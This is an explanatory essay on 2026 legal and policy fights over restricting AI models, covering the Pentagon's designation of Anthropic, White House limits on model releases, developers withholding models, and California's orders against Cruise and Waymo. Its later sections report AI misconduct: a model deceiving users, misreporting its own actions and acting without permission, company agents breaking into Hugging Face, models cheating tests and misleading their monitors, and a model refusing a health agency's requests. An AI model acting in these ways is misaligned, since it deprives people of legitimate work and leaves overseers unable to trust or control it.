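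The government argued that Anthropic had merely bargained over a contract, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. Lin answered that limits on government use of powerful AI are a matter of great public concern, even when they come up in a negotiation. On the claim about a quiet refusal, the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic clearances and praise. The private emails between Michael and Amodei stayed courteous, and the government's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers.

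The two-year history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pentagon's policy had changed. In January, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so the department would no longer accept limits it had once tolerated. The change could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It cannot explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated business, or why Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and Lin relied heavily on that mismatch.

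Courts give the government more latitude when it manages its own employees and contractors, weighing their right to speak against its need to run its operations. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have failed it anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

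### Notice before the order

The Fifth Amendment requires "due process of law" before the federal government deprives anyone of liberty or property. Courts decide how much process is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that officials could stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him a full hearing. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure used will produce a mistake (and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk), and the public interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

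The government said that Anthropic had no protected interest to weigh, and Lin disagreed. A company has no right to a government contract, but it has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as other companies. Hegseth took that right away from Anthropic and officially stigmatized it by labelling it a potential adversary. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

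The risk of a mistake was also high. Michael's main fear came from a misunderstanding about who controls a deployed model, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. The company did not see the factual basis for its designation until after it sued.

On the public interest, Lin accepted that national security can justify acting before giving notice. A suspected financier of terrorism, for example, will move his money if the Treasury warns him that it is about to freeze his accounts. But the government has to show a particular reason for urgency, and here it had none. Anthropic could not alter the versions already in use, and the Pentagon controlled when any new version went in. Secrecy did not prevent notice either, since the government had filed its entire record on a public docket.

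Lin held that without such a reason, officials must tell the company what they plan, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The thirty days Hegseth allowed for a later appeal did not make up for skipping this step. She drew the rule from D.C. Circuit decisions on terrorist designations and from an August 2026 ruling about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The required process is much simpler than a trial and could take days rather than months. Regulators can still issue emergency orders where they can explain why harm would come before the company could answer.

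### The definition and the missing steps

Lin also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Even giving the Pentagon's predictions the greatest deference, she saw no articulable basis to suspect that the company planned sabotage.

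Before a designation, the statute also requires the Secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain to Congress which ones he considered. In his papers, Hegseth asserted that conclusion without discussing a single alternative. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

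The government conceded the procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin replied that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not rule out that better information could have changed his mind. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious because the stated reasons were implausible and contradicted the evidence. Anthropic won these statutory claims without a trial, although it bore the burden of persuasion.

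Anthropic lost some of its claims. It had argued that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because the company had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent an allegation that a president exceeded his statutory authority does not by itself raise a constitutional question. She also ruled for the agencies that had taken no action, and rejected one statutory claim against the Commerce Department, NASA and three others that had taken only interim steps. These losses made little practical difference because she blocked the government-wide ban on other grounds. A company that faced a similar ban but had no evidence of retaliation would have a harder case.

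The main criticism of her order is that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the Washington case, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). The order partly answers the criticism because it does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. The uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers but a much weaker reason to ban the supplier from the rest of the government.

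### The D.C. Circuit and the second designation

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked for a stay, which would have suspended the second designation while the judges considered it. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The panel called the legal questions novel and difficult and did not say who was likely to win. It based its decision only on which side would suffer more in the meantime.

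The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they saw this as a contained financial risk to one company. The lawsuit had not silenced Anthropic, and its refusal seemed to have attracted some customers. They thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology during an active conflict. Anthropic regularly sent updates containing safeguards it had chosen, had recently disagreed with the Pentagon about permitted uses, and had publicly accused it of lying. The judges added that they "do not lightly override" the department's judgements on national security.

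The panel differed from Lin partly because the measures before them differed in breadth. The second designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. Judges have good reason to hesitate before telling the military which software to run in wartime, but that reason does not apply to a contractor's unrelated business. The panel also deferred before it had established a central fact. In the same order, it asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them.

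By the hearing on 19 May, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke mainly about trust and possible "new red lines". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the heated rhetoric and the worry about a kill switch, since the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

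The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the final opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The result depended largely on the wording of section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

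Lin had found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority was concerned with a different kind of restriction, refusals trained into the model. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading nearly any AI supplier meets the basic definition. The Secretary must still make other findings, such as that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but these constrain the Secretary only as far as courts are willing to check them.

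On the constitutional claims, the majority concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused the contract terms, not because of its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). It also rejected the due process claim. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority excused the missing procedure as harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning rewards stubbornness, since the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it is to show that a hearing would have been useless. Lin had refused to assume that a hearing would have made no difference.

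Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

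Both judgments stand for now, so the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's order still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. After her ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### How a court detects pretext

Officials rarely admit that their stated reason hides another one, so courts infer it. In the leading case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had reached the decision. Lin applied the same method. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes her as giving the government the deference it is owed, then testing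 its claim against its own words and timing.

The sequence of events counted heavily because the analysis came after the conclusion. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only earlier document the government offered in support was a contractor's background report, dated two days after the ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the risks the government later claimed. The speed of the decision was not suspicious in itself, since real emergencies also lead to fast decisions.

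The government's conduct was also inconsistent with its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

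Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Lin had unusually good evidence of motive because both men stated their motives in public. A more discreet official could have issued the same designation and left much less evidence.

The record contained little evidence, and the government's reasons kept changing. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, his second declaration omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The change suggests that the government was looking for a justification after the fact, although officials can also drop a claim because they learn it was wrong.

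How strongly some of these signs suggest pretext depends on which danger the law requires the government to fear. If the danger is sabotage, Michael's friendly email is strong evidence of pretext, because no contract would stop a saboteur. But the email is consistent with the danger the D.C. Circuit majority had in mind, since a contract that removed the limits might also remove much of the reason for the designation. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is consistent with that danger too, as the Pentagon could have thought Claude valuable but too restricted. A broad trigger therefore makes pretext harder to prove, because an official who wants to punish a company will usually also have a lawful reason to act.

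Lin could also make these comparisons only because the Administrative Procedure Act required the Pentagon to produce its record and defend it. The Commerce Department's June order was exempt from that kind of review. A company subject to such an order could still bring constitutional claims, for which judges may consider evidence outside the agency's file, but it would first have to persuade a court to make the government hand over that evidence.

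## Models held back without a legal order

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon cited statutes when they acted against Anthropic. Several other models in 2026 reached only a few customers, or none, without any order being issued. In some cases officials asked the developer to hold the model back, and in others the developer chose to. Neither kind of restriction requires a legal trigger, a hearing or written reasons.

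### Two requests from the White House

On 7 April, Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. The company gave access only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Later that month it proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials were concerned about security and computing capacity.

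The security concern is understandable because each new organisation is another place from which access could leak. The second concern, about computing capacity, is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was seeking access for itself, so officials may have worried partly about sharing Anthropic's computers with 70 more organisations.

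The second request came in June, while Fable 5 was offline. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick the day before the news broke, and Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

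OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. Executives said they could not share how the White House decided on each name, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

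OpenAI's own tests suggested less danger than the request implied. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge how much harm a model could enable. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The source who spoke to Axios compared the model with Mythos but cited no test results.

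CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official was probably right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best model off the market within hours, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

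### Voluntary testing under the June executive order

The government already had a way to test models before release, through voluntary agreements with developers. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements they had made in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Congress had not given CAISI permanent legal standing.

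President Trump added a second system on 2 June, when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days of access, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

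Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This partly reflected legal limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had discussed in a Lawfare interview why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release. But under a standard clause, the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought officials had made the voluntary system compulsory could not sue them for breaking the order.

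*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the finished framework with a handful of companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models were covered, or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a case for hiding the test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. There seems to be less reason to hide how the government chooses partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a result.

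### An approval regime with unknown criteria

Ball argues that the voluntary programme had in effect become a licensing regime in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he worked, also published the essay on 26 June. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in faster approvals.

His main complaint is that nobody knew how to get a licence. In his view, even the officials had not worked out which safeguards would make them comfortable with a wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. Until they had a standard, they would refuse every laboratory's request to release such a model. They also had an incentive to refuse, because people blame an official for letting a dangerous model through but rarely notice the harm caused by delaying a model's release.

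Ball doubted a good standard would arrive soon, partly because the government lacked experts. Officials had pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Washington Post reported that the White House worried about his ties to Anthropic. Ball also expected any standard written in June to be out of date by September.

He accepts that the dangers are real and that the government has to act. But he thinks restricting releases case by case has major drawbacks. Laboratories earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. They also need many real users to find out which safeguards are too strict or too loose. And if only the government and about a hundred companies can use the best models, people who are already powerful will gain more power in ways the public cannot see.

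Events have only partly confirmed Ball's argument. The government did not always refuse, since it let Fable 5 return on 1 July and did not block GPT-5.6 on 9 July, before the framework was finished. The wait for GPT-5.6 was also short. If a model earns most of its profit in four months, thirteen days is about a tenth of that time, and OpenAI had some paying customers throughout. Ball's point about unknown criteria has held up better, because the government eventually set thresholds but disclosed them to only a few companies. He would prefer government-licensed independent auditors to check the laboratories as a whole.

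### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask companies for things, and companies may agree, but the First Amendment limits this when officials use threats to get a private company to suppress someone's speech. The Supreme Court first set out the rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited them afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

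The Court saw this as informal censorship. It objected that the commission used a vague standard, gave publishers no notice or hearing, and acted without a judge's supervision. Critics of the GPT-5.6 request have similarly complained about the lack of published criteria or an appeal.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the rule to Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told the insurer Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce them. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message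 as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

On these criteria, the evidence that the White House coerced OpenAI is mixed. Lutnick had power over the company, and less than two weeks earlier he had shown how he was willing to use it. But nobody has reported that he or anyone else threatened OpenAI, and a source told Axios that the company began working with the government on the release before Anthropic lost Fable 5. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step that it did not want to become the "long-term default", which sounds more like reluctant agreement than giving in to coercion.

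A challenger would also have to show that the request suppressed speech. *Bantam Books* was about books and *Vullo* was about a group's political advocacy, but the government would say it was limiting access to a hacking tool. Judges would have to decide how far the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes, which neither case addressed. The free-speech group FIRE has called the request a "power grab", according to The National (2026).

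The developer is unlikely to sue, because it needs the government's goodwill for its next model. Its customers might, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*, even though the commission had written only to their distributors. Customers would have to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case brought by social media users whose posts had disappeared, because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. OpenAI's customers could prove this more easily, since OpenAI publicly said it was limiting the preview at the government's request.

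Even a strong lawsuit would probably come too late. GPT-5.6 was widely available within two weeks, and a court would likely dismiss the case once the restriction had ended. Damages are also hard to get. After the Supreme Court sent *Vullo* back, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo, the official who was sued, was immune from paying any because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The constitutional limit therefore matters mainly as a warning to officials and does little for a company that has to decide within a day how to respond to a phone call from the White House.

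### Developers that held back their own models

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April because of its own test results. According to AI Law Wiki, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. Anthropic published its reasons and wanted defenders to have time to fix the flaws before others could exploit them. But a developer that holds back a model gains only as much time as its competitors need to catch up. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, estimated that other companies would match the model in six to eighteen months. Less than three months later, a source described GPT-5.6 to Axios as "Mythos-like."

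OpenAI's first voluntary halt in 2026 came in August, when it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules and announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This reverses the usual burden of proof, since OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was safe, without having to establish that it was dangerous.

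OpenAI had also stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It delayed larger training runs for longer, and says it restarted the main one on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements. Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

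On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell just short on safety.

The evidence came from alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in these tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, at times misreporting what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said the model did worse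 than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how badly the model did, or whether rival models already on sale would have passed.

The government's classified test would probably not have caught these problems, because it measures hacking ability rather than honesty. OpenAI could also act before any customer had used the model, while an outside body would first have had to learn that something was wrong.

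Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to release a model, and the board can overrule the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly gave such decisions to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". In both companies, the people who make the decision are also responsible for the company's income. The board is the safeguard, but its members also owe duties to the company.

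On 18 November, OpenAI described the GPT-6.1 decision as a delay while it brought the model up to its internal standards, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI also described Control Room, a system that lets staff monitor the computing jobs its models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

### What staff were reported to believe in November

On 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen people, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

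The staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who reportedly warned about unreleased models had two main worries. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat on them. The other was that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources described tests in which staff found it difficult or even impossible to keep a model under control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

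Two dozen anonymous sources are not a representative sample, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, many of them probably own shares in their companies, so they had something to lose by speaking. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price before trading opened that day. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if only the company's own staff use it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases despite the expense. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* reports that Anthropic had also put off the early training of a recent model to improve security first.

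### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The expected-loss rule shows why this could happen even if the executives are careful and honest. Suppose again that halting a harmless model costs $1 billion and leaving a dangerous one running costs $50 billion, so halting makes sense if the danger is more than about 2% likely. If the company pays the whole cost of the halt but only a tenth of the damage, or $5 billion, its own threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. It would then keep running a model it thought was 10% likely to be dangerous, even though society as a whole would be better off if it stopped.

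Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back a model, because customers can move to a rival that does not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the leading companies agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which they would need further safety guarantees, but no binding agreement exists.

For these reasons, a company's decision to hold a model back is better evidence about the model's safety than a decision to release it. When OpenAI gave up the GPT-6.1 launch, it acted against its immediate interests, so it probably had serious concerns. But a company can also advertise how powerful a model is by calling it too dangerous to release, and a company short of computing power loses less by serving only a few customers.

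Secrecy limits what others can learn from these decisions. If OpenAI published the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, other developers could run them on their own models, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI's next model had really improved. Outsiders also cannot appeal these decisions, so a hospital that wants Mythos to check its software has no one to complain to if Anthropic turns it down. An employee who thinks a release is reckless can only go to managers, the board or the press. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

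## California's orders against Cruise and Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to driverless taxi companies and can restrict, suspend or revoke those permits under rules it has published. It suspended Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the state's freeways.

### How the DMV grants and withdraws permits

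State law forbids a company to run driverless cars on public roads without DMV approval, so the DMV can stop one without having to reinterpret an older law. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes carrying paying passengers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes three rounds of public comment on the current rules between April 2025 and February 2026. The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

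California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker of ordinary cars to log at least 50,000 autonomous test miles in the conditions where it plans to operate. The company must specify those conditions, such as the area and the weather, and apply again before adding a new type of road. It must also describe its safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV approves the application only if it is satisfied that the system meets this standard, so the company bears the burden of proof. But the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech points out, so the department has considerable discretion.

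Once a company has a permit, the DMV can suspend it with or without advance notice.

| | Suspension after notice | Immediate suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Possible triggers | Unreasonable risk, breaking the rules, submitting misleading information, ignoring a request for information | Imminent hazard, misrepresenting safety information, an open federal recall of the driving software |
| Notice | 30 days | None |
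| Hearing | Before the order takes effect, if the company asks within 10 days | Within 21 days of a request, which the company must make within 5 days |
| Effect of the order before a decision | On hold | In force |

An imminent hazard is a condition with a substantial likelihood that someone may be severely injured if the cars keep running until the DMV finishes investigating. The department therefore doesn't have to wait for an injury or prove what caused a fault, but it must explain why it can't finish investigating before it acts, which is harder than showing that the cars are risky.

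The DMV can also impose milder restrictions than a suspension, such as reducing the number of cars, their hours or the types of road they use, or requiring a human in the car. It can do any of these immediately if there is an imminent hazard. After a suspension, the company must take the affected cars off the road and tell their owners why. To get back on the road, it must describe how it has fixed the problem, and the department must lift the order once it is satisfied. At a hearing on an immediate suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue, and the DMV's director or another DMV employee decides.

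### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, then fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

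Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented this. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, because they expected the video to show it. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

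On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The department set no end date, but said it had told Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement.

Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. It laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, when Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the time and money the business would need in a competitive market, so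 the suspension was not the only cause, but it had shut Cruise out of its main market while Waymo kept growing.

Cruise had a software fix for the dragging within weeks, but rebuilding trust took much longer. The DMV gets most of its evidence about driverless cars from the companies that run them, so it has good reason to treat a misleading account as a safety problem in itself. Under the 2026 rules, it can suspend a company on 30 days' notice for submitting incorrect or misleading information, without deciding whether the company meant to deceive. Police officers can now also issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the department evidence that the company does not control.

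The rules in force in 2023 let the DMV order an immediate suspension whenever it determined that a company's cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The 2026 version replaced that phrase with "imminent hazard", which gives a company more grounds to contest a suspension. The definition of "imminent hazard" also covers making a severe injury worse, as the Cruise car did.

### Waymo's bar from freeways

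Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes a Waymo engineering director who said that freeway collisions are "higher severity" because of the speed. Later that month, the DMV extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

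Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

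Waymo responded by limiting its freeway driving so that its cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove through coned-off lanes (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). That brought the total since 1 October to eleven, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026), which is hard to accept after a recall and two rounds of fixes for the same fault.

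The DMV found an imminent hazard and issued its order on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited vehicles repeatedly entering zones where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and fixes made after the May incidents. The order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It applies only to freeways, so Waymo can keep carrying passengers on other streets. Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

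The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also voluntarily stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. It then recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis over the closed lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reported around the beginning of December that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and that its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Read literally, the DMV's rule on open recalls would let it suspend the whole California fleet immediately, but the DMV has not restricted the rest of the service.

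A ban on all freeways is broader than the fault requires, since most stretches have no construction. The DMV could have barred the cars only from known work zones, but the cars did not reliably recognise closures, and a narrower limit that Waymo had just tried failed within three days. The company can also program a freeway boundary, and the police can check it.

### A good average and a specific hazard

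Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). Waymo chose the method for this comparison, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

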